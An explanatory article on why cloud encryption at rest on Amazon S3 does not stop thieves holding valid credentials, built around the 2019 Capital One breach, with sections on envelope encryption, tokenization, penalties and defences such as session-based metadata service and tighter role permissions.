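# Why cloud encryption at rest does not stop credential-based data theft

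## How cloud storage encrypts data and who can have it decrypted

Encryption at rest is the encryption of stored data, such as files on the disks in a cloud provider's data centres. The provider's storage service encrypts each file when writing it to disk and decrypts it whenever it answers a permitted request. Amazon, Microsoft and Google do this by default for customers' files, and security auditors routinely check for it.

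In credential-based data theft, the thief obtains the secret values that a program or employee uses to prove its identity to the cloud. The thief then sends ordinary requests to the storage service, which decrypts the data before returning it, so the thief needs no access to the disks. A well-documented case is the 2019 theft from the American bank Capital One.

Capital One kept the stolen files on S3 (Simple Storage Service), the file store of Amazon's cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS). S3 stores each file, with some descriptive metadata, as an object in a container called a bucket. AWS introduced encryption at rest for S3 in 2011 as an option customers had to switch on. S3 has encrypted every new object automatically since January 2023, according to AWS's *Amazon S3 Encrypts New Objects By Default*. AWS's *Protecting data with server-side encryption* states that, for anyone with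 valid credentials and the right permissions, "there is no difference in the way you access encrypted or unencrypted objects".

People who do not work with S3 often expect encryption at rest to prevent data theft. In April 2024, the US cybersecurity agency CISA warned of a breach at Sisense, a business-intelligence company, and the journalist Brian Krebs reported, citing sources, that attackers had copied several terabytes of customer data out of S3. Some commentators guessed that Sisense had left encryption off and that turning it on would have protected the data. Grzelak (2024), in *S3 Bucket Encryption Doesn't Work The Way You Think It Works*, replied that the setting was probably irrelevant if the attackers downloaded the data from S3, and tested each kind of S3 encryption to show why.

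### Identities, roles and credentials

Every request for a private object in S3 comes from an identity, and AWS allows or refuses the request according to that identity's permissions. AWS keeps track of identities in a system called Identity and Access Management (IAM). Some identities belong to a single person or program and have a lasting password or access key, but a role does not. AWS's *IAM roles* defines a role as an identity with specific permissions that can be taken on temporarily by whoever needs it, such as an employee, a program on a rented server, another AWS service, or an outside auditor. The role's trust policy lists who may take it on, and its permissions policy lists what it may do. A user who takes on a role cannot use their own permissions until they leave it.

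Instead of a password, AWS issues temporary credentials to whoever takes on the role. They last from a few minutes to several hours, up to twelve for a role session, and AWS rejects them once they expire. The holder can request new ones while still allowed to use the role. Programmers therefore don't have to write a permanent secret into their code, where an attacker might find it. On a rented server, however, every application can access the credentials, according to AWS's *Temporary security credentials in IAM*. A flaw in any one application can therefore expose the role they all share.

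AWS requires programs to sign their requests for encrypted objects with their credentials. A valid signature proves that the sender has the credentials, but not how the sender got them. A thief who copies a role's credentials can do whatever the role can do until they expire, unless the customer has restricted the networks from which requests may come. If the role has permission to fetch stored objects (s3:GetObject), the thief has that permission too.

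### Envelope encryption

The owner of an encrypted file has to protect its key. AWS's Key Management Service (KMS) protects master keys by holding them inside dedicated cryptographic hardware. AWS built KMS with no way to export a master key in readable form. To use a master key, a program must send a request to KMS, which performs the operation inside the hardware and logs it.

That hardware is a poor place to push terabytes through. Trail of Bits' *Cloud cryptography demystified*, a guide from a security-auditing firm, advises developers to use the key service for encrypting other keys and to encrypt the data itself elsewhere. S3 follows this pattern, known as envelope encryption. When a customer stores an object M under a master key MK, S3 requests a new data key from the key service. The key service generates a data key DK, encrypts it under MK, and returns both the plain and the encrypted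 version. S3 then stores two things side by side:

- C = Enc(DK, M), the encrypted object
- W = Enc(MK, DK), the encrypted or "wrapped" data key

It removes DK from memory as soon as it can. To recover the object, someone has to undo the two encryptions in the opposite order:

- DK = Dec(MK, W)
- M = Dec(DK, C)

The data and the data key are both encrypted with AES-256-GCM, a standard cipher that uses 256-bit keys and detects tampering. The encrypted data key can safely be stored next to the encrypted data because only the master key can decrypt it. Someone who stole the disk would have both, but would still have to search through about 10^77 possible keys.

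Envelope encryption also has practical advantages. AWS points out that moving an object to a new master key MK′ only requires re-encrypting the data key. W becomes Enc(MK′, DK), and C, which may be very large, stays the same. A customer can make every object under MK unreadable in one step by disabling MK. S3 also sends the key service a label with each data key, by default the object's identifier, and the key service will unwrap W only if the later request includes the same label. The label appears in the log, so the customer can see which object each use of the key was for.

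MK never leaves the hardware unencrypted, so an identity can use it only through the key service. The right to do so is the key permission, which AWS calls kms:Decrypt. AWS's *KMS key access and permissions* states that no identity has any right to a key unless a policy explicitly grants it and no policy denies it. The main such policy is the key policy, a set of rules attached to the master key. Customers write the key policy for keys they create.

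### A permitted read, step by step

AWS's *Forward access sessions* (2025) describes how a role named data-reader downloads from a bucket whose objects S3 encrypts using the key service. The download can be written in the formulas as follows.

1. A program with data-reader's temporary credentials sends S3 a signed request for the object. The request contains no key, and it need not even name one.
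2. S3 checks that data-reader has the storage permission for this object.
3. S3 sends W to the key service, with a request to decrypt it on data-reader's behalf.
4. The key service checks that data-reader has the key permission for MK.
5. The key service computes DK = Dec(MK, W) and returns DK to S3.
6. S3 computes M = Dec(DK, C), removes DK from memory, and sends M to the program.

The program makes one request and receives M. It never handles C, W, DK or MK. The connection between S3 and the program is encrypted separately, which protects M from eavesdroppers until it reaches the program. S3 and the key service each check permissions, but they check the same role, so stolen credentials for a role with both permissions pass both checks. The thief can then make the same request as the program, which requires no knowledge of cryptography.

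A failed permission check returns an error message and no data, not even an encrypted file. Grzelak uploaded a short text file under S3's default encryption, downloaded it, and could read it. He got the same result with a master key he had created himself, because his identity had permission to use the key. He then changed the key policy so that nobody could decrypt with the key and tried to download the encrypted version, but S3 refused the download. Sallai reviewed the same options in *Encryption options for S3 objects*, a 2020 article for programmers, and concluded that an outside observer has no evidence that S3 encrypts anything, since every successful response arrives in plaintext.

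An earlier essay by Sallai in *Encryption in the cloud* explains how cloud encryption differs from the familiar kind. On a laptop, a thief needs both the encrypted file and the key to read the data. A cloud customer normally receives neither, and instead needs one permission to access the object and another to use the key. How much protection this adds depends on whether different identities hold the two permissions.

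Not every read leaves this trace. Reading millions of objects normally means millions of calls to the key service, each of which costs money, so AWS offers an option that keeps a short-lived intermediate key inside S3. AWS's *Reducing the cost of SSE-KMS with Amazon S3 Bucket Keys* puts the saving at up to 99 per cent. S3 still contacts the key service at least once for each requester, but later reads that reuse the intermediate key skip the key service, so they trigger no check of the key policy and add no entry to its log. A customer who withdraws a role's key permission in an emergency presumably cannot count on the change taking effect at once.

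### Four arrangements on S3

The object in the trace is encrypted under a customer-managed key. S3 customers have other options, which differ in what someone with only the storage permission can obtain.

| Arrangement | Who holds the key | Where decryption happens | What someone with only the storage permission receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service-managed key (the default) | S3 | Inside S3 | Plaintext |
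| Customer-managed key | The key service, under a key policy that the customer writes | Inside S3, after the key service unwraps the data key | An error |
| Key supplied with each request | The customer | Inside S3 | An error |
| Client-side encryption | The customer, who may keep the master key in the key service | In the customer's own program | Ciphertext |

AWS's *Using server-side encryption with Amazon S3 managed keys (SSE-S3)* describes the same two layers for the default encryption, with a unique key for each object and another key that encrypts that key. S3 manages both keys, and a user needs no key permission to read an object. Sallai found no observable difference between SSE-S3 and no encryption.

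With the key service, a reader gets the "error" in the table's second row only if the customer has created the key and has left that reader off the list of those who may use it. If the customer chooses the key service but does not create a key, AWS creates one for the account, with a policy the customer cannot change. According to a copy of that policy posted on AWS re:Post, AWS's question-and-answer site, every identity in the account that is authorised to use S3 can decrypt data through S3. A reader in the same account then needs only the storage permission, as under the default. AWS also offers two layers of encryption for customers whose compliance rules require it, but S3 removes both layers before returning the data.

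When the customer supplies a key with each request, S3 uses the key and does not store it. It keeps only a keyed hash, which it uses to check the key supplied with later requests. Grzelak got an error when he left the key out and another when he supplied a wrong one. Sallai calls this arrangement a password. It stops a thief who has only the role's credentials, but every person, program and AWS service that reads the data needs a copy of the key. AWS's *Using server-side encryption with customer-provided keys (SSE-C)* reports that most modern users have given it up for that reason. AWS's *Amazon S3 starts rolling out new security best practice* (2026) records that in April 2026 AWS began to switch the option off for all new buckets, and for existing buckets in accounts that had no objects encrypted this way. Customers who still want it must turn it on.

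Of these arrangements, only client-side encryption allows S3 to return ciphertext. The customer's own program encrypts the data before upload and decrypts them after download. According to AWS's *Protecting data by using client-side encryption*, S3 treats the encrypted file like any other. S3 still adds its own encryption at rest and removes it for a permitted reader, but the customer's encryption remains. The "client" can be any program outside the storage service, including one on a server rented from AWS. The program often encrypts its data keys with a master key in the key service. A role with permission both to read the files and to decrypt with that master key can then still recover everything, although its holder has to run the decryption themselves.

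Google calls the four options default encryption, customer-managed, customer-supplied and client-side encryption keys. Microsoft's Azure calls them Microsoft-managed keys, customer-managed keys, customer-provided keys and client-side encryption. With customer-managed keys on Google Cloud, unlike on Amazon, a "service agent" that belongs to the storage service needs permission to use the key, and the person who requests the object does not. As long as the key is active and the service agent may use it, anyone with the storage permission receives plaintext. Azure works similarly, with the storage account using its own identity to unwrap the key for reads and writes. A customer on either cloud can cut off all readers at once by disabling the key, but can't use key permissions to block only some readers, as a customer can on S3.

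### A two-terabyte checkpoint

The same process applies to AI models. Model weights, also called parameters, are the numbers a model learned in training, and anyone who has both the weights and the code to run them can run the model. A checkpoint is a stored copy of the weights. For a model with one trillion parameters at two bytes each, the checkpoint is 10^12 × 2 = 2 × 10^12 bytes, or 2 terabytes (TB).

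Suppose a company stores this checkpoint on S3 under a customer-managed key. The disks then hold about 2 TB of ciphertext and a wrapped copy of a 32-byte data key. The master key is stored separately in the key service's hardware. If the company splits the checkpoint into 1,000 files of 2 GB each, the disks hold a different wrapped data key for each file, and the one master key can unwrap them all. Someone who stole every disk from the data centre could not run the model. They might learn the names and sizes of the files, since AWS encrypts an object's contents but not its metadata.

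A reader whose role has both the storage and key permissions gets 2 TB of plaintext weights. If the checkpoint is split into 1,000 files, S3 and the key service go through the six steps at least 1,000 times, but the reader's program only has to request the files. At ten gigabits per second, the download takes about 27 minutes, well within the twelve hours a role session can last.

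## What was stolen from Capital One and what stayed unreadable

In March 2019, Paige Thompson, a software engineer, used credentials for one of Capital One's AWS roles to copy the personal details of about 106 million people from the bank's S3 buckets. Capital One had encrypted the files, but Thompson received them decrypted. Nearly all the Social Security numbers stayed unreadable because the bank had stored substitutes in their place.

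### The theft and its discovery

*Complaint for Violation of 18 U.S.C. § 1030(a)(2)*, by the FBI agent Martini (2019), gave the first detailed account of the theft. Prosecutors filed it on 29 July 2019, the day Capital One made the theft public. Twelve days earlier, a stranger had emailed the bank to say that some of its S3 data seemed to be on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. The bank found a file there, dated 21 April, that contained three commands and a list of more than 700 of its storage folders. The first command obtained credentials for a role that Martini calls `*****-WAF-Role`, with asterisks for the characters he left out. The second used the role to list the folders, and the third copied data from whichever folders the role had permission to read. The bank tried the commands and confirmed that they worked, although it could extract data from only some of the folders.

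Capital One (2019) reported that it discovered on 19 July that an outsider had obtained customer data on 22 and 23 March. It estimated that the breach affected about 100 million people in the United States and 6 million in Canada. Most of the data came from credit card applications made between 2005 and early 2019, which included names, addresses, phone numbers, email addresses, dates of birth and self-reported incomes. Thompson also copied credit scores, credit limits, balances, payment histories and fragments of transaction data from 23 days.

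Capital One's logs had recorded the intrusion as it happened. On 22 March, requests sent through Tor, a network that hides a user's location, used the WAF role to list the bank's folders several times. The bank told the FBI that the role does not normally list folders. It also found that the role had opened one of the stolen files only once between 1 January and 20 July, on the day of the theft. The bank learned of the theft only from the stranger's email, almost four months after the listing.

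Thompson had worked on S3 as an engineer at Amazon but left more than two years before the thefts began. *United States of America v. Paige A. Thompson* (2025), the Ninth Circuit appeal court's ruling on her sentence, describes how she scanned millions of internet addresses associated with AWS for vulnerable systems. She obtained credentials from at least 200 organisations and stole data from at least 30 of them. She copied stored data only where the credentials permitted it. Some of the other credentials presumably gave no access to stored data, but the court did not say how many.

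### How a server can give away its role's credentials

A web application firewall (WAF) screens requests from the internet before they reach a website. Krebs on Security (2019) reported, citing a source with direct knowledge of the investigation, that Capital One had misconfigured its open-source WAF, ModSecurity. Martini wrote only that a misconfigured firewall let outside commands reach a server and run on it.

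Customers who later sued the bank and Amazon identified the method as server-side request forgery, according to *New Class Action Over 2019 Capital One Data Breach* (2021). In this kind of attack, an outsider gets a server to make a request that the outsider could not make directly. A rented server on AWS gets its role's temporary credentials from an internal service that responds only to programs on that server. Such a server often runs a firewall that forwards requests from outsiders. If the firewall's settings let an outsider choose the destination, the outsider can have it forward a request to the internal service. Because the request comes from the server, the service replies with the credentials, and the firewall passes them back. The outsider can then use them from another computer without ever needing a password. AWS has since introduced a way of issuing credentials that is harder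 to exploit like this.

In the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Superseding Indictment* (2021), prosecutors argued that by using the credentials to send each copying request, Thompson implicitly claimed to be a user with permission to send it. S3 accepted the requests because the signature was valid and the role had the storage permission.

Martini does not explain why a role apparently meant for a firewall could read credit card applications. *What We Know about the Capital One Data Breach* (Rich, 2019), a security analyst's commentary on the complaint, traced the theft from the firewall's settings to the role's credentials and then to the buckets. A role with fewer permissions would have blocked the last step, even with the firewall misconfigured.

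### What the encryption did

Capital One wrote in the Q&A section of its announcement that it encrypts its data as a standard, but that the unauthorised access "also enabled the decrypting of data". It did not explain how. Encryption on S3 was still optional in 2019, so the bank had evidently chosen some form of it. The public record does not establish which form it chose, whether it used a master key in the key service, or what the key policy allowed.

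The three commands in the GitHub file obtained credentials, listed folders and copied files, but none decrypted anything. If the bank had used client-side encryption, S3 would have returned ciphertext, and Thompson would have had to decrypt it herself. S3 therefore probably decrypted the files, although she may have used other commands that she did not save in that file.

S3 could have decrypted the files for the WAF role under either of two common arrangements. If the key was service-managed, the bank had no separate permission to use the key that it could have denied the role. If the key was customer-managed, the bank must have allowed the role to use it, either by name or through a rule covering many roles, and a stricter key policy might have stopped the download. The key service's logs could show which arrangement the bank used, but the log entries that Martini describes cover only connections,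 folder listings and file copies.

In an online chat in June 2019, Thompson wrote "its all encrypted" while discussing the stolen data. She may have meant that she had encrypted her own copies, since the surrounding messages are about archiving the data and moving it off her server. That reading fits the bank's admission a month later better than the idea that the bank's encryption was still in place.

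In the lawsuits that followed, the customers' lawyers wrote that "one key unlocks both sets of doors", meaning the firewall and the encryption. Minsky's *Amended Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Federal Securities Laws* (2020), brought for investors who sued over the fall in the bank's share price, alleges that Capital One automatically decrypted data for anyone with its credentials. Capital One's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2020) summarises the investors as alleging that Thompson had credentials that "automatically decrypted all the data available".

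This is close to what the bank itself admitted about the result, but it is imprecise about the mechanism, because credentials do not themselves decrypt anything and the WAF role could read only some of the folders. The investors' broader claim that any credentials would have worked goes beyond the evidence in the criminal case. That claim never reached trial because a judge dismissed the suit in September 2022, as The D&O Diary (2022) reported.

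### How tokenization protected some fields

Capital One had also tokenized certain fields, "most notably Social Security numbers and account numbers". Tokenization replaces a sensitive value with a substitute, or token, that only a separate system can turn back. The bank described its own tokens only as cryptographically generated, but a simplified example shows how they fit with the encryption. Suppose an application contains a name, an address, an income and a Social Security number (SSN). Before the record goes to S3, the bank's tokenization system uses its own key, TK, to compute a token T, which takes the number's place in the record M:

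- T = Tok(TK, SSN)
- M = (name, address, income, T)

S3 then encrypts the record as C = Enc(DK, M). When the WAF role requests the file, S3 decrypts C and returns M. The thief can read the name, address and income, but sees T in place of the Social Security number. Recovering the number requires the tokenization method and TK, neither of which S3 has.

The bank said the tokenized data was protected because tokenization uses a different method and different keys from the encryption. Separate keys would not have protected the original numbers if the WAF role had also had permission to use the tokenization system, because Thompson could have retrieved them with the same stolen credentials. The bank's statement that tokenized data "remained protected" suggests either that the role had no such permission or that she never tried to retrieve the numbers, and Martini mentions no attempt.

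Tokenization protected only the fields the bank had applied it to. Martini lists names, addresses, dates of birth and credit histories among the data without tokens, and an identity thief can use these even without a Social Security number. The investors alleged that the last four digits of each applicant's Social Security number also leaked, but the bank's list of stolen data does not include them.

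Capital One has continued to use tokenization. When it launched a data security product called Databolt, it reported running more than 100 billion tokenization operations a month across hundreds of applications, according to PYMNTS's *Capital One Launches Data Security Solution Databolt*. A large bank can evidently tokenize short fields on that scale and still use its data.

### The identity numbers that leaked

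Some identity and account numbers leaked in readable form. The FBI complaint reported early counts of about 120,000 Social Security numbers and 77,000 bank account numbers, and the bank announced higher counts the same day.

| Data | What Capital One reported |
|---|---|
| US Social Security numbers | About 140,000 exposed, and about 4,700 more found in 2021; over 99 per cent not compromised |
| Linked bank account numbers | About 80,000 exposed |
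| Canadian Social Insurance Numbers | About 1 million exposed |
| Credit card account numbers | None compromised |
| Log-in credentials of customers | None compromised |

The best clue to why the American Social Security numbers lacked protection is in the bank's letters to victims. In one version of its *Notice of Data Breach* (2019), Capital One told the recipient that the thief obtained their "Business Tax Identification Number (TIN), which was your Social Security number". In the United States, a person who runs a small business alone can use their Social Security number as the business's tax number. The bank would then have held the number in a field for business tax numbers. If it tokenized the field for Social Security numbers but not this one, the number would have been readable here.

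This explanation is an inference, since the letters do not give a cause. It may apply to only some victims, because another version of the letter mentions a Social Security number but no business. The leaked bank account numbers may have a similar explanation. They belonged to accounts linked to secured credit cards, which customers back with a cash deposit, and the bank might have stored them separately from the account numbers it tokenized.

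Capital One reported on its website that on 27 January 2021 it had found about 4,700 more people whose Social Security numbers were in the stolen files. It had been analysing the files for a year and a half by then. The delay would make sense if the numbers were in unexpected places, but the bank did not say where it found them. Its filing in the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* gives the exact figure as 4,678 and a new total of 198,419 "impacted customers". The filing does not break down the total, which presumably also includes people who had only a bank account number stolen.

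The breach exposed the Social Security numbers of about 140,000 of the 100 million Americans affected, or roughly one in 700, and the Social Insurance Numbers of a million of the 6 million Canadians, or one in six. The bank's announcement does not explain the difference. It lists Social Security numbers as a tokenized field but does not mention Social Insurance Numbers, so the bank may not have tokenized the Canadian numbers as consistently. An officer of the bank swore in a Canadian lawsuit that no Social Insurance Numbers were involved, according to the Quebec Superior Court's *Royer c. Capital One Bank (Canada Branch)* (2023). The bank's figure of a million is more credible because it was an admission against the bank's interest and remained on its website in later updates.

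### Penalties and the dispute over blame

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks, fined Capital One $80 million in August 2020. The OCC's *Consent Order* (2020) dates the failures to around 2015, when the bank began moving its systems to the cloud without an effective process for assessing the risks. The OCC found weaknesses in the design of certain network controls, data loss controls and the handling of alerts. It also found that internal auditors had missed numerous gaps, and that the board had failed to hold managers to account for some of the gaps the auditors did report. Capital One neither admitted nor denied the findings.

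None of those findings concerns encryption or keys, but the order is short and describes the failures in general terms, so this does not prove that the bank's key arrangements were sound. The regulator emphasized controls that limit or detect access, and the weakness in handling alerts is consistent with a theft that went unnoticed for months. Cleary Gottlieb's *OCC Imposes $80 Million Penalty in Connection With Bank Data Breach* (2020), a law firm's note, called the fine the first significant penalty against a bank over a data breach. The OCC and the Federal Reserve, which supervises the parent company, also issued cease-and-desist orders.

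A jury convicted Thompson in June 2022 of wire fraud and six counts of computer fraud and abuse. The trial judge sentenced her to time served, roughly 100 days, and five years' probation. In March 2025 the Ninth Circuit set the sentence aside as unreasonable and sent the case back for resentencing. Thompson had not sold or distributed any of the data, and Capital One says the government believes it has recovered all of it.

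The Quebec judge observed that Capital One and Amazon had each, more than once, attributed ultimate liability to the other. Capital One acknowledged a "configuration vulnerability in our infrastructure", but said this type of flaw is not specific to the cloud, because companies' own data centres use the same infrastructure elements. In the Quebec case, Amazon blamed the bank for misconfiguring the firewall and granting too much access. The customers argued that Amazon shared the fault, because server-side request forgery was a well-known technique and AWS had built in no protection against it.

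The evidence supports part of each argument. The bank controlled the firewall's settings and the role's permissions, and changing either could have prevented the theft. AWS designed the internal service that gave out the credentials, and only AWS could change that design for all its customers. Thompson's former job at Amazon looks less important, since Rich found no sign in the complaint that it played a part.

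In September 2020 a federal judge in Virginia let most of the American customers' claims against Capital One and Amazon go ahead, as reported in Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Can't Avoid Consumer Claims From Capital One Cloud Hack* (2020). The parties then settled for $190 million, according to Moore & Van Allen's *Capital One Reaches $190 Million Settlement*, and the court gave final approval in September 2022. They settled before any trial could decide how to divide the fault between the bank and its cloud provider.

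## The view that storage encryption is for lost disks and access control is the defence

Encryption at rest is designed to protect data on lost or stolen disks. The Capital One thief used credentials instead, so the theft did not test that protection. Many cloud security specialists conclude that storage encryption protects against the loss of hardware, and that companies must limit what each identity can do and where its credentials work to stop a thief with credentials.

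Corey Quinn, who writes the newsletter Last Week in AWS, made this argument in January 2023, when S3 began to encrypt every new object. He wrote that encryption at rest "solves precisely two problems". It makes the data on a disk unreadable to anyone who gets the disk out of an AWS building, and it satisfies auditors. Quinn thought the first problem hardly arises, because AWS wipes or destroys its disks before they leave and outsiders have confirmed this. He concluded that S3's change does no more than satisfy auditors, since it "automatically checks the box for you".

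Grzelak concluded from his tests that "S3 decryption works more like access control than decryption". In his view, encryption can therefore prevent a download but does not protect data that a thief has already downloaded.

Scott Arciszewski, a security engineer who used to work on cryptography at AWS, thinks the confusion starts earlier, when developers decide to encrypt before working out whom they want to keep out. In *Encryption At Rest*, Arciszewski (2024) wrote that the threat model "is often undefined". He values disk encryption for protecting data when hardware is discarded or stolen, "not preventing data leakage to online attackers". He has heard colleagues dismiss encryption at rest as security theatre, and he rejects that as an absolute claim but grants it "a nugget of truth".

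None of them recommends turning encryption off. Encryption costs nothing on S3, and Sallai's *Seamless S3 encryption does not imply better security* advises treating it as the default without assuming the data are any safer.

### Which attackers encryption at rest stops

Disks do go missing outside AWS. *Encryption at rest* (Pettitt, 2017), a paper for the security consultancy NCC Group, describes two burglars who posed as maintenance staff at Sydney Airport in 2003 and walked out past a security desk with two servers. A British health service trust received a £200,000 fine in 2013 after hard drives from its computers turned up on eBay. A contractor had certified the drives as destroyed, but one still held the records of 2,000 children and 900 adults. Disk encryption would have made those records much harder, if not impossible, to recover.

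Disk encryption would not have helped in Pettitt's larger cases. In June 2017 someone found a US Republican Party database of 198 million voters on S3, open to the public. Pettitt assumed the underlying disks were encrypted. He may have been wrong, since encryption on S3 was still optional, but S3 would have delivered the same readable files either way. He also mentions dozens of cases in which employees used access their employer had given them to look up people's records without a work reason. *Encryption of "data at rest" in servers* (Wesemann, 2015) made a similar point about intruders who come in over the network and gain administrator rights.

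With S3's default encryption, the results are as follows.

| Attacker | What the attacker gets |
|---|---|
| Burglar who takes a disk or server from the data centre | Ciphertext |
| Buyer of a discarded disk | Ciphertext |
| Data-centre employee who can reach the disks but not the keys | Ciphertext |
| Anyone on the internet, if the customer has made the bucket public | Plaintext |
| Employee who misuses permitted access | Plaintext |
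| Intruder who takes over an application that reads the data | Plaintext |
| Thief with the credentials of a permitted role | Plaintext |

The programmer Simon Willison wrote that encryption at rest protects against physical access to a powered-down disk "and little else" (Willison, in *Encryption At Rest*, a note on Arciszewski's essay).

### Why regulators and auditors still require it

AWS's *Securing Data at Rest with Encryption* says company policy, industry rules or government regulations may require customers to encrypt stored data. Grzelak says every cloud standard requires it, often because people believe it prevents data theft. Compliance checks can favour the weaker method. He gave S3's default encryption a pass for compliance and client-side encryption a fail, because AWS's security tools and most auditors cannot detect encryption done before upload.

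Breach-notification laws give companies another reason to encrypt. In California, a company must tell residents when an unauthorised person acquires their unencrypted personal information. If the information was encrypted, California's *AB 2828* (2016) requires notice only when the thief also acquired the "encryption key or security credential" and the company reasonably believes that this could make the data readable. *SB 446*, which amended the law in 2025, kept this condition and set a deadline for notice of 30 days from discovery, which has applied since January 2026. A company may take longer if the police need it to (Data Protection Report, *California tightens data breach notification timelines, imposes 30 day notice requirement*, 2025).

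If a company loses data through a stolen role, it probably can't win the exemption by arguing that it encrypted the files and the master key never left the key service. S3 sent the thief plaintext, so the thief acquired unencrypted information. A lawyer might reply that the information counts as encrypted because the company stored it that way, but the thief also acquired a credential that made it readable. The exemption is more likely to cover fields such as Capital One's tokenized Social Security numbers, if tokens count as encryption, because Thompson apparently never had the means to recover the numbers from the tokens.

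The US health department reached a similar conclusion about laptops in its 2016 guidance on ransomware. A lost laptop with an encrypted disk is low-risk if its owner had shut it down, according to AAPC's *When Ransomware Attacks, Here's What You Must Do*. If malicious software gets onto the same laptop while the owner is logged in, the disk encryption has already been undone and the patient data count as unsecured. The department then presumes a breach unless the organisation can show a low probability that anyone compromised the data, according to Ropes & Gray's *HHS Issues New Guidance on Ransomware* (2016). S3 answering a permitted request is like the laptop in use, whereas a disk in a data centre is like the one that is shut down.

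### Making credentials harder to steal

Amazon's main response to the theft was to change how a server hands out its credentials. In 2019 the instance metadata service, the internal service that issues them, answered any simple request that reached it. Google already required extra identifying information in each request, as the security manager Evan Johnson pointed out in Krebs on Security's *What We Can Learn from the Capital One Hack* (2019). Two US senators asked the Federal Trade Commission to investigate whether Amazon had broken the law by leaving its customers exposed (*Wyden and Warren to FTC*, Office of Senator Ron Wyden).

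In November 2019, AWS's *Add defense in depth against open firewalls, reverse proxies, and SSRF vulnerabilities* announced a second version of the service, which works in sessions:

1. A program on the server opens a session with a PUT request, a type of request that browsers and websites seldom use.
2. The service replies with a secret token, which works for up to six hours and only from that server.
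3. The program includes the token in every later request, including the one for the role's credentials.

An outsider who uses a firewall to forward requests must now also get a token, which requires a PUT request. AWS found that the vast majority of misconfigured firewalls do not let PUT requests through. The service also does not issue a token if a request has a header showing that it came through a proxy. By default, the reply containing the token cannot travel beyond the server, so a server misconfigured as a router cannot relay it.

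An unsigned critique on dotat.at, apparently by Johnson, called the change underwhelming. The critic argued that firewalls and proxies are meant to forward every type of request, so a misconfigured one could still forward the PUT request, and that some do not add the telltale header. The critic mainly objected that customers had to enforce the new version themselves, server by server.

The bank's exact firewall settings are not public, but the firewall reportedly ran ModSecurity, which is used with the Apache web server, and AWS lists Apache among the proxies that normally add the header. With normal settings, the new version would probably have refused Thompson a token, stopping her before she had any credentials. The bank would also have had to turn off the old version, because AWS left both on by default. As a fallback, customers who were still switching could set a bucket to reject credentials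 issued through the old version.

The old version has been slow to disappear. AWS announced in 2023 that new server types would support only the session-based version, but customers could still re-enable the old one during the transition (InfoQ, 2023). AWS warns that servers launched before mid-2024 may still use it.

Short-lived credentials would not have stopped the theft, because the ones Thompson took were already temporary. A server's credentials typically change about every six hours, according to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. Thompson copied files on 22 March and listed the folders again on 21 April, so she almost certainly went back for fresh credentials. A short lifetime helps when a credential leaks once, for example in a published file, but it does little while the attacker can keep fetching new ones.

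### Limiting what stolen credentials can do

Giving the WAF role fewer permissions would have blocked the copying, but in practice it is hard to know which permissions a role needs. *Netflix's Layered Approach to Reducing Risk of Credential Compromise*, a 2018 talk by Bengtson and McPeak, described software that continuously removes permissions an application has not used, so an application that nobody uses eventually has none.

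Similar software at Capital One might well have removed the WAF role's permission to list folders, which the role did not normally use. Thompson would then have had to guess more than 700 folder names or find them elsewhere. It is less certain that the software would have removed the permission to read files. If the firewall regularly read some other file from S3, a tool that only recorded whether a role used S3 at all would have left that permission in place.

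Netflix also blocked credentials issued to a server from working anywhere else, and treated any attempt as a sign of theft. Will Bengtson, one of the two speakers, became Capital One's director of cloud security around June 2019, after the theft but before the bank knew about it.

Until AWS introduced an easier method in 2023, customers who wanted to restrict credentials to certain networks had to write each network's identifiers into their rules by hand (AWS, 2023). Each credential issued to a server now carries that server's internal address and the identity of its private network. AWS's *How to use policies to restrict where EC2 instance credentials can be used from* shows how a rule can compare these with the origin of a request and refuse the request if they differ. One such rule can cover every server in an organisation.

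The check only works on requests that go through an endpoint, a private connection between the customer's network and the AWS service. The rule blocks all other requests, including legitimate ones, so a customer has to set up endpoints first and write exceptions where AWS doesn't offer them. AWS has since added conditions that accept requests only from an organisation's own endpoints, but only some AWS services support these conditions, according to Tenable's *From Brittle to Scalable*.

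A condition like this would have stopped Thompson when she tried to list the folders, even though her credentials were genuine. Martini traced her requests to Tor and to a commercial service that hides its users' addresses, and the U.S. Attorney's Office says she copied the files to a server at her home. The condition does not stop a thief who can send the storage requests from the bank's own server, because those requests come from an allowed source. Thompson might have been able to do this if the firewall would also have forwarded requests to S3, but she had no need to try.

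### The objection that access rules keep failing

All these remedies depend on somebody setting the rules correctly, which Capital One failed to do. Johnson told Krebs that running services on AWS takes specialised knowledge that is "hard to learn and hard to get right". Rich Mogull, who founded a cloud security firm, added that companies often leave the move to the cloud to software developers with little security training. Expertise doesn't guarantee correct rules either, since one of Thompson's other victims sells data and threat protection.

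The record after 2019 also supports the objection. Tenable's *A New Incentive for Using AWS VPC Endpoints* cites a review by three security researchers that listed credential theft through server-side request forgery among the four main causes of cloud security incidents in 2022, when the session-based metadata service had been available for about three years. SiliconANGLE described testers who obtained working AWS credentials another way, through a flaw in a software development kit. An Amazon spokesperson, defending the company in The Hill's *Democrats call on FTC to investigate security of Amazon servers*, said that Thompson could have used a number of other methods, given the access she already had. If so, fixing the metadata service alone might only have delayed her.

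Defenders of access control can answer that S3's encryption depends on the same kind of rule. A careless administrator can allow too many roles to use a key, just as they can allow too many to access a bucket. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier makes a related point in *Data at Rest vs. Data in Motion*, where he writes that encrypting stored data "doesn't reduce the number of secrets that must be stored securely" but only makes them smaller.

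They can also point to Netflix, which Bengtson told the security company Duo had hundreds of thousands of servers and about 4,000 software deployments a day. Nobody could check that many permissions by hand, so Netflix automated the work. An organisation-wide rule that ties credentials to their servers protects even a role with too many permissions, like the one at Capital One.

This view is convincing for S3's default encryption, because a thief with permission to read the stored data needs no separate permission to decrypt it. It is less convincing for a customer-managed key, which has its own policy. That policy can be wrong too, but if someone other than the storage administrator writes it, one person's mistake no longer exposes the data.

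## The view that a separate key policy adds a second permission

A customer who creates a master key can have one team manage the bucket and another manage the key. Amazon recommends this to customers who want encryption to protect against more than a lost disk. AWS's *How to use KMS and IAM to enable independent security controls* gives an example in which the storage team mistakenly lets unauthorised users read a bucket. Those users still get an error because the key team never gave them permission to decrypt. The data leaks only if both teams mistakenly give the same identity access.

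Security specialists call this separation of duties, meaning that no single identity or person holds all the permissions needed for a harmful act. Amazon's argument is compatible with Grzelak's observation that decryption on S3 works like access control. Amazon treats the key as a second access control, which is useful because someone else manages it.

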